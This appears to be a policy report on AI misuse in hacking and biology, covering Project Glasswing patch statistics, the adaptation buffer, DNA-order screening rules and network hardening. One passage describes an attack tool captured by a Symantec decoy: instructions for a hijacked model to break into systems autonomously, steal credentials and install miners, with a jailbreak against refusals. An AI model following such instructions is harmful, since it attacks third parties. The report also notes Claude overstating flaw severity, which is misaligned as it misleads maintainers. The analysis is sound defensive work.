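These cases are evidence that researchers who already have skills and laboratories want AI help. They don't show that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon, and Anthropic says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check its judgement of the suspicious ones because it has withheld the necessary details.

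Anthropic could investigate these cases partly because Claude is a closed model, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. If the same researchers had used a private copy of Kimi K3, its developer would have had no messages to examine. A lack of reported misuse of open-weight models is therefore very weak evidence that nobody misuses them.

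### How biology differs from hacking

In cybersecurity, an attacker needs to find only one unprotected system, while the defender has to protect them all. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* compares this with biology, where a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that the attacker currently has the advantage. But an attacker has that advantage only after obtaining a working weapon, which is much harder to get than a working cyberattack.

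One reason is the speed of feedback. The 3AM attacker could retry a failed command within two minutes, and an agent can do this all night. But cells take days to grow, and a beginner may not learn until the end that an early step went wrong. A model can suggest the next attempt instantly, but the beginner still has to wait for the cells to grow.

Physical work also limits the number of attempts. Hackers can tolerate a low success rate because trying another target takes little effort, but each attempt in biology uses up materials and laboratory time and may endanger the person making it. Automated laboratories could allow more attempts if models learned to run them, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not cover models used with such laboratories.

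Because cyberattacks are common and mostly limited in scale, defenders can study them and improve. Society has very little comparable experience of biological attacks, and a long period without a mass-casualty attack is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Nobody has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon in the 31 years since the Tokyo subway attack. If the yearly chance of such an attack was constant, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as about 9%. Nearly all of those years also came before capable AI models existed.

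Cyber and biological attacks differ most in their worst outcomes. A cyberattack can shut a hospital or expose millions of records, but a pathogen can spread from person to person through a population without immunity. RAND cites the influenza pandemic of 1918, which infected about a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years. The pandemic shows how much harm a transmissible disease can do, but because it arose naturally, it is not evidence that anyone could cause such a pandemic deliberately.

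Slowing a single attacker can therefore matter more in biology than in hacking. Keeping a strong hacking model from one gang prevents only some of many attacks, and the gang can often use another model. In biology, few people have both the intent and the means, so stopping or detecting one project could make an enormous difference. A lone novice might give up if a model refused to help or a supplier refused an order. A state programme has its own experts and suppliers, and Guerra doubts that safeguards on models alone would slow it.

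## Restricting access to gain time for defence

A developer often cannot tell from a customer's request what the customer intends. To keep a dangerous capability from a gang or a novice, the developer may therefore have to withhold it from nearly everyone. Developers that do this usually say they are gaining time, but the time is useful only if defenders make enough progress before others develop the same capability.

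### The adaptation buffer

The term "adaptation buffer" comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep models capable of catastrophic misuse away from malicious actors indefinitely, by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards to models.

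Toner accepts that such misuse could kill thousands or even millions of people. She objects that the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of capability, and any fixed level gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent control of AI would similarly mean monitoring more people and more ordinary computers each year, while catching a smaller share of the dangerous ones. She therefore expects it to be ineffective and to damage freedom.

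She still thinks delay is worth having. While only a few closed models have a capability, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The length of this buffer is:

B = t_wide − t_forecast

Here t_wide is the date when the capability becomes widely available, and t_forecast is the date when people can clearly foresee it. Keeping new models closed for a while delays t_wide. Better testing and forecasting make t_forecast earlier, which lengthens the buffer between the two dates without restricting anyone.

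### Objections to relying on a buffer

Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. Progress may be so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. The buffer also helps only if defenders use it to repair their systems. If they repair nothing, attackers later use the same capability against the same systems, and the restriction has only kept a useful tool from honest users.

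Some people think defenders will keep an advantage anyway because they can always use a newer model than attackers have. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. But a better model does not help a hospital that lacks the staff to install what the model recommends.

Restricting access cannot gain time for defence if the capability has already spread. Lawfare raises this objection but also reports that one open-weight model, Kimi 2.5, was weaker than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws, the abilities Anthropic restricted.

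The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that restricting access concentrates control over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies and draws attention and money away from making computer systems more secure. This is a serious criticism of restriction used alone. It applies less clearly to Project Glasswing, because Anthropic combined the restriction with free use of the model for defenders.

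### Who gets access

Anthropic later added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Its Cyber Verification Program lets vetted security professionals use models without some of the usual cyber safeguards, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The "CVP" entry on CyberBench, which scored well above the ordinary Claude Opus 5.5, probably refers to this programme.

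OpenAI has two comparable programmes. One, Trusted Access for Cyber, loosens restrictions for security professionals who verify their identity. The other is Daybreak. An OpenAI announcement reproduced by Mediafax names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and the research firm Calif among the users of GPT-6 Cyber. According to Hacktron's *php2shell*, a skilled researcher in Daybreak used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind roughly 69% of websites, and worked with its maintainers on a fix.

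These programmes mainly reach organisations that write or test software. The schools and clinics that ransomware gangs attack benefit only when their suppliers issue fixes and somebody installs them. Anthropic also excludes Chinese companies. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn says Glasswing and Daybreak have done a lot of good, but notes that the companies behind them now sell both as products, with free credits for security organisations.

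A study described in a social media post that Mediafax embeds estimated the effect of access by comparing 13 large American companies in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which were excluded. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 extra per company each month on a base of 29. Flaws found by their own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40%. That is probably the better estimate because those companies are more like the 13, although Anthropic chose the 13 and may have picked companies that were about to do more security work anyway. Some of the benefit also spread to companies without access, because outside researchers who had worked on the 13 companies' software moved on to other targets.

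For biologists, the equivalent of these programmes is an exemption from the filters that block hazardous questions, like the one given to participants in the 2025 laboratory trial. Vetting is harder in biology. A security team can often prove that it owns the software it wants to test, but a virologist's name and employer reveal little about the purpose of their research. As Biopreparat shows, even the researcher may not know that purpose. Stricter vetting would catch more of the dangerous projects, but would also exclude harmless scientists at small institutions or in countries the developer does not serve.

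### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table compares its figures for 2 November with those for 22 May. The May figures come from Techzine and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
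| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in just over five months, but Anthropic reported 3,491 new ones in the same period, so the backlog tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it. It should take less time than that, because some reports are wrong and maintainers will decide others are not worth fixing.

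Even the backlog leaves out most of the candidate flaws, since only 13% had reached a maintainer by November. Anthropic says human checking limits the pace. Nine days after the launch, the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026) had already described the bottleneck as moving from finding flaws to fixing them.

Anthropic has tried to speed things up by leaving more of the checking to maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to them without review by an outside security firm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a new tool, OSS Scanner, that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. This can create a lot of work for maintainers. The article reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34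 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities. Curl has had unusually thorough audits, so other projects may find their reports more useful.

Outsiders also dispute the totals. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 that Anthropic claims. Late record-keeping may explain part of the difference. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions when the magazine's article appeared, so 629 is best read as the developer's own figure.

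Anthropic's model, Claude, also overstated how serious the flaws were. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Slow reporting therefore wastes effort and gives attackers time to find the same flaws.

Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. The share of reports patched has doubled since May but is still small enough to support his first complaint. Anthropic has partly answered the second with a ledger that stores a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check the details against it once they are published.

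Companies that maintain their own software did much better. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are one example, and Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November and more than 5,100 during the year, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Not all of this is due to Glasswing, because Microsoft also has its own AI system for finding flaws. But the contrast suggests that paid staff who can write, test and release fixes matter at least as much as access to the model.

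The number of patches is a poor measure of harm prevented, since attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop (2026) reports that attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. The unpatched backlog may therefore be less dangerous than it looks, but many of the completed fixes may also have prevented no harm.

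### From a published fix to an installed one

Anthropic's figure of 629 patches covers fixes that maintainers have released, and the company warns that users may not have installed them widely. There is no public count of the systems that have installed them. Hacktron explains that some systems stay vulnerable for months or years because they depend on old software, cannot be taken offline or have nobody maintaining them.

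Installing a fix can be laborious. Hackaday explains that a flaw found in Java in November was in the runtime, the program that runs Java software, so administrators have to replace every copy of it, including those packed inside other applications. Installing fixes quickly is also risky. An April 2026 update could send certain Windows servers into a loop of restarts, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), and an administrator who has dealt with that will want to test the next update before installing it.

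Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports a finding by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant that at least one criminal or espionage operation no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. The buffer is therefore also useful for installing patches, because defenders have fewer attackers to race against while good exploit-building models are still scarce.

Software makers have started releasing security fixes faster. Oracle now issues its main security updates monthly instead of quarterly. The makers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, release fixes more often because researchers keep independently finding flaws that AI tools have already found. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Those customers get patches sooner but have to find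 out for themselves whether they work.

### Anthropic's warning and the results of November

Anthropic warned early on that capability comparable to that of Mythos would be widely available in six months, a year or perhaps two, which means between October 2026 and April 2028. Its chief executive also suggested that open-source models and Chinese developers could match Mythos, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*.

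On some measures the buffer lasted less than six months. In Anthropic's tests, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August, built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports those figures and says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models. Anthropic has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but it also has an interest in showing that Mythos is exceptional, and the result undercuts that second claim.

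Two tests in November support the view that the gap is narrow in finding flaws and attacking simple networks. In the Vals comparison, DeepSeek's model came close to a restricted OpenAI model. In the other test, the company A Security hid 14 flaws in specially built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, which is only one flaw fewer. The test did not include Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

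In late October, Hacktron found a much wider gap on a harder task. It gave five models a working exploit for the PHP flaws and asked them to adapt it to a realistic server. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 made partial progress but could not break into the server after more than 20 hours, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at the first step. One task from a security vendor is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding that open-weight models trail most at complete exploits.

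The lower end of Anthropic's forecast was therefore about right, or perhaps slightly too long, for what Mythos Preview could do in April. Defenders still have a buffer against the more advanced models that developers restricted later.

### An illustrative calculation

Defenders benefit fully from a buffer only if they can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix before attackers get a comparable model. The time they need is:

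T = t_find + t_fix + t_install

If finding a flaw takes 30 days, fixing and disclosing it takes 90, and reaching half of the affected systems with the patch takes another 55, the total is 175 days, or nearly six months. These numbers are illustrative. The 90 days match the publication window in Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Garrity describes it in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, but the 55 days are assumed, not measured from Glasswing patches.

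Suppose too that attackers get a comparable open-weight model after four to seven months (about 122 to 213 days), the lag that UK AISI measured for earlier models. The last two columns of the table show the number of days between half of the systems having the patch and attackers getting the model. A minus sign means attackers get the model first.

| Assumption | Days until half are patched | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
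|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 90 + 55 days | 175 | −53 | +38 |
| Finding takes 7 days | 152 | −30 | +61 |
| Installing takes 14 days | 134 | −12 | +79 |
| Fixing takes 14 days | 99 | +23 | +114 |
| All three are this fast | 35 | +87 | +178 |

A better model mostly shortens the first stage, which has the least time to save. Faster fixing helps most, and it is the only single change in the table that puts defenders ahead even with a four-month lag. It is plausible for some flaws, since Techzine reports that serious open-source flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But that average may leave out harder flaws that were still unpatched, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

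The calculation understates the time defenders need in two ways. First, it stops when half of the systems are still exposed. If half of the remaining systems install the patch every 55 days, reaching 90% takes about 183 days after the fix appears and 303 days in total, which is longer than either lag. Second, it assumes that work on a fix starts as soon as a model finds the flaw. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, 87% of its candidate flaws had not yet reached a maintainer.

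Publication rules can leave unpatched systems more exposed. Anthropic's policy includes a 45-day wait between a patch and the publication of details. At the assumed rate, only about 43% of systems would have the patch by then. A longer wait would protect users who are slow to patch from attackers who rely on the published details, but not from those who can reconstruct the flaw from the patch.

### Why biology needs a longer buffer

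Defences against biological attacks take years to build. The fastest vaccine development so far, for COVID-19, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorised vaccines, and it benefited from earlier research on related viruses and enormous public funding. Manufacturing and distributing enough doses took much longer. Every dose of a vaccine has to be made, transported and given to someone, whereas a software maker can copy a finished patch to every customer at almost no cost.

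Other defences are slow for different reasons. Disease surveillance needs laboratories, trained staff and regular sampling in many places. Screening of DNA orders works poorly if some suppliers don't take part, so governments may have to write and enforce rules. Toner also suggests broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, which would help against threats nobody has identified yet, but both are still research problems. Stockpiling protective equipment is among the few measures on her list that a government could largely complete within months.

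GLM-5.2 trailed closed models in biology by only a few months. If restricting the best models gains no more than that, it is too little time to develop a new vaccine. The difficulty of laboratory work adds delay regardless of who has the model, though newer models may have removed some of that difficulty.

That makes early forecasting more important in biology than in hacking. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. A government that starts work on vaccines and screening after such a warning has more time than one that waits until a developer restricts a model.

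## Controls and defences outside the model

DNA screening, well-run networks and vaccines limit harm whichever model an attacker uses, so they still work after a capability has spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such measures adaptation and compare them to climate adaptation, which reduces the damage from warming that emissions cuts don't prevent.

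### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it harmfully, and the use causes an initial harm that leads to a wider impact. Controls on models address development and diffusion, while adaptation addresses the stages that follow once a capability has spread. Adaptation takes three forms. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, by denying attackers something they need or by threatening punishment. Defence makes harmful use less likely to succeed. Remedy reduces the damage once it has succeeded.

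One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The same scheme fits a pathogen, though they do not work through that case. The initial harm is the first infections, and the impact is the epidemic that follows.

| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Deliberate release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers, better detection of intruders | Screening of DNA orders, a credible threat of tracing the attack to its source |
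| Defend | AI tools that find and fix flaws, networks for sharing warnings | Vaccination in advance, cleaner indoor air |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, rehearsed repairs, compensation | Early detection of the outbreak, treatment, new vaccines, protective equipment |

A power company can end most of the harm from an outage by restoring the grid, and it can practise doing so. An epidemic, however, grows while people prepare their response. If infections double every three days, a response that starts ten days earlier faces about a tenth as many cases (2^(10/3) is about 10). Health authorities therefore gain a lot from early detection, but they would still much rather prevent the first infections.

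Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work. They also admit that adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI is changing much faster than that.

### Computing power for training and for use

Advanced chips are physical goods that few companies make, so governments can restrict who buys or rents them. Such restrictions can slow the training of new models, as American chip controls may be doing in China. They do much less to limit the use of models that people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

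A rough calculation shows the difference. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and UK AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on its simulated company network. Even if K3 used all its parameters for every token, one such attempt would take:

2 × (2.8 × 10^12) × 10^8 = 5.6 × 10^20 operations

The largest Chinese training runs took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, about 36,000 times as many. The real difference is probably larger, since very large models usually use only some of their parameters for each token. In 2026, an attempt on a simulated network with DeepSeek's models cost only $1 to $3. A limit on computing power low enough to stop such attempts would also stop much ordinary business.

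Memory is a more serious obstacle, because a model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Compressed to four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them would take about 44 high-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, or ten data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each, and the model needs extra memory while it runs. Few individuals own this much hardware. But Gemma 4 31B, the open-weight model that rediscovered a Mythos flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, needs only about 16 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on one gaming card. Hardware requirements therefore restrict private use of only the largest open-weight models, and this limits access to their capabilities only while smaller models cannot match them.

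Someone who cannot buy the hardware can rent it, so cloud providers could check their customers' identities. Such checks would deter some people and leave a record for investigators. They work better against large training runs than against attacks, because a customer who rents thousands of chips for months stands out, while one who rents ten for a night looks like any small company.

Many users of open-weight models pay a hosting company by the token rather than renting chips. The host can filter and monitor requests and ban accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. If the main hosts did this, they would restore some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. An attacker could still look for a host without these controls, but would have fewer to choose from.

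### Attackers who use other people's models

Attackers can also avoid the bill and the identity check by taking over a model that someone else pays for. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up in the summer of 2026 to look like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool sent it their complete working instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

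The operators instructed the model to scan the internet for targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The operators also included descriptions of about 74 tools and a jailbreak to stop commercial models from refusing. Symantec found that none of the individual techniques were new, but thought that combining them in one self-directed agent lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign.

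The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most of them only looked for model services, tried stolen access keys or searched for exposed settings, so the total is not a count of attacks with hijacked models. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec could not see how well the tool would have worked. Still, the evidence shows that attackers actively look for unprotected models and have built tools to use them.

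Hijacking weakens every control that depends on knowing the customer. The cloud provider has checked the hijacked model's owner rather than the hijacker, and banning the account would also affect the owner. Companies that run their own models can counter hijacking with ordinary security measures. They can require a login, keep test systems off the open internet and set spending limits, which would also alert them to unusual use.

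### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biology offers a better point of control than computing power, because someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence has to get the DNA or RNA from somewhere. Most laboratories order it from specialised companies. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the American think tank IFP, points out that an order shows who the customer is and what they want. IFP considers synthetic DNA currently the most promising place to intervene.

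DNA suppliers screen orders in two steps. Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack describes this from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Many companies belong to an industry group with a common screening protocol, but membership is voluntary. A company that skips the checks saves money and may win orders that others refuse.

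Established suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to want binding rules, which would impose the same costs on their competitors. Their argument could still be right, and people with different interests agree with it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies also have an interest, since screening puts the burden on DNA suppliers rather than on them.

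### What tests of screening have found

Journalists exposed the first gap in DNA synthesis controls before most suppliers screened orders. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* recounts how Guardian reporters ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a home address in 2006. The controversy may have helped bring about the screening systems that followed.

Later tests showed that screening could also fail. In an FBI-approved experiment that Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of a past pandemic virus. The fragments were harmless on their own, but the suppliers had not recognised them as parts of the virus.

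AI also weakens screening software that looks for similarity to known threats, because a design model can change a protein's sequence so much that it no longer resembles the original, while possibly keeping its function. The Atlantic Council cites a finding from late 2025 that most commercial screening missed proteins that AI had redesigned. Microsoft Research studied this weakness in its Paraphrase Project, treating it much like a software flaw, and worked on a fix that made screening more robust. A missed sequence is not necessarily dangerous, since a heavily redesigned protein may no longer work, and only laboratory tests can show whether it does.

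CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concludes that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once novel organisms are fairly easy to design, though it puts that ability well beyond current AI. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a writer who works on AI in bioengineering thinks current tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch. If so, lists of known threats still cover most of the near-term danger, provided screening software also recognises altered versions.

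Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants to see that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep it uncertain which suppliers might let a bad order through. Auditors who published their results by name would therefore put pressure on careless suppliers but also show attackers where to order.

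Suppose these targets are met, so that each supplier has an 80% chance of screening orders, and one that screens has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous order. A single dangerous order is then caught 72% of the time. If an attacker tries three suppliers at random, the chance that at least one ships the order is 63% (1 − 0.72^3), and the chance that at least one catches it is 98% (1 − 0.28^3). A persistent attacker will therefore probably succeed if suppliers only refuse bad orders, but if they also report them quickly, the police will probably hear of the attacker and may be able to act in time.

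### The rules at the end of 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA and RNA orders, replacing a framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy from approved suppliers. These suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
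- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The 2024 framework initially asked for checks on each stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A shorter minimum makes it harder to hide a dangerous sequence in small pieces. Under the new policy, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

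The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover companies, individuals or laboratories that use private money. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also change the policy without asking Congress.

王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that several scientists welcomed the policy but pointed to further gaps. Esvelt worries that someone could still split an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work on time.

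Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every gene synthesis provider to screen orders and customers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to impose that requirement, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, and in mid-November NTI urged sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. At the end of 2026, the United States has a policy tied to research funding but no federal law requiring all suppliers to screen.

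Britain and the European Union are working on rules too. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states must adopt them before they take effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American laboratories.

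That incentive is weaker for suppliers with few American customers. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which warns that customers could send orders to more permissive countries. It recommends that the US and Chinese governments discuss screening in their talks, since neither has a strong reason to oppose it and the burden falls mostly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

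### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Ordinary screening does not work for it because no supplier sees the sequence. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but the buyer may later use it for something else, sell it or let others use it.

The machine itself therefore has to do the screening. The 2024 framework already called for manufacturers to build this in from October 2026 (summarised in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* suggests that cryptography could make secure, centralised screening possible even for machines without a network connection. It also proposes controls on the chemicals the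 machines consume, which users have to keep buying.

Gronvall is concerned about the machines that laboratories already own, because the policy applies to new ones and only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones. How much this matters depends on how fast the technology improves. If benchtop machines become much more capable and easier to get, as IFP expects, the older machines will matter less than whether the newer ones really have secure screening built in.

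### RAND's nine measures

Screening stops some people but hardly affects others. In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy for preventing pandemic-scale biological attacks. It combines nine measures, on the principle that stopping different attackers takes different obstacles.

| Purpose | Measures | Attackers they mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with few resources |
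| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals with few resources |
| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of model use, and sharing of warning signs | Determined groups that get around the restrictions |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to outbreaks | States and well-funded groups |

Restrictions hardly slow a state with its own experts and suppliers, so RAND wants to change how such a state weighs the risks and benefits of an attack. If investigators can trace an attack, the state risks retaliation. An attacker also has less to gain against a country that can contain an outbreak quickly, so RAND sees public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios.

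Unlike the other measures, deterrence works only on attackers who expect to survive and care what happens to them afterwards. A group that wants to bring about the end of the world, or a person who expects to die in the attack, may not mind being identified. Rapid response would still save lives in that case, but by limiting the harm rather than deterring the attack.

AI may also weaken some of these obstacles. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (Guerra, 2026) lists help with getting around biosecurity controls as a separate risk from help with building known weapons and the design of new ones. For example, if a supplier relies on a customer's written explanation, a model may be able to write a convincing one for anybody.

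### Combining weak signals

Someone preparing an attack might ask several models for help, order DNA from different suppliers and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see something slightly unusual that probably has an innocent explanation. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND argues that these signals can form a recognisable pattern when someone analyses them together, but that no single company can do this analysis.

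Suppose one customer in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a certain kind of warning sign is 20 times as common among attackers as among other customers. If the signs are independent, the odds that a customer with k of them is an attacker are:

odds = (1 / 100,000) × 20^k

| Warning signs | Innocent customers for each attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 3 | about 12 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 |

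A police force could investigate 12 people to find one attacker, but not 5,000. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general.

This estimate can go wrong because it assumes the signs are independent. Genuine virologists also ask models about viruses, order viral DNA and buy laboratory equipment, so a virologist who shows one sign is likely to show the others. Three signs together are therefore much weaker evidence than the table suggests. Investigators would need signs that separate attackers from virologists, such as a false address or an institution that has never heard of the customer.

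Sharing this information would require companies to tell each other or the government what their customers are working on, which raises questions about privacy and trade secrets. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately gives off no signal, so the more widely such models spread, the more this kind of detection depends on purchases of DNA and equipment.

RAND warns that some of the nine measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Restrictions could also slow useful research. To address this, Guerra proposes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that only legitimate scientists get access to the most sensitive tools and data, as already happens with some human genome data.

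### Making networks harder to attack

Cyber attackers can get everything they need over the internet, so defenders have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, but they do control the systems under attack. Most of the documented attacks with AI agents relied on leaked or reused passwords, default settings and flaws that already had a fix, so the most useful defences are long-established ones.

Hardening means closing these easy routes, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at every remote login and switching off unused services. Defenders can do this without knowing which model the attacker has.

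Old systems are harder to deal with. Once a manufacturer stops issuing fixes for a product, any flaw found later stays unfixed, and models are now finding many more flaws. The owner can replace the system, disconnect it or place it behind another machine that filters what reaches it. Replacement is the safest choice but often the most expensive. For a hospital, it may mean giving up a scanner that still works because its operating system is fifteen years old.

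An organisation should also assume that an attacker will eventually steal a password, and limit what each password can open. If one administrator's password works on all 1,000 of a company's machines, an attacker who steals it can reach every machine. If the company divides the machines into 20 equal groups with separate passwords and blocks most traffic between groups, the same theft exposes only 50 machines. Backups kept offline or under a separate account can let the company recover even after its defences have failed.

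Detection stops an attack only if defenders respond before the intruder finishes. An organisation whose staff read security alerts the next morning would have had time to stop the attack on the British schools, which lasted nine days, but not the ShinyHunters affiliate who needed three hours. To stop an intruder that fast, it would need software that cuts off suspicious accounts automatically, and would have to accept that the software will sometimes lock out an employee.

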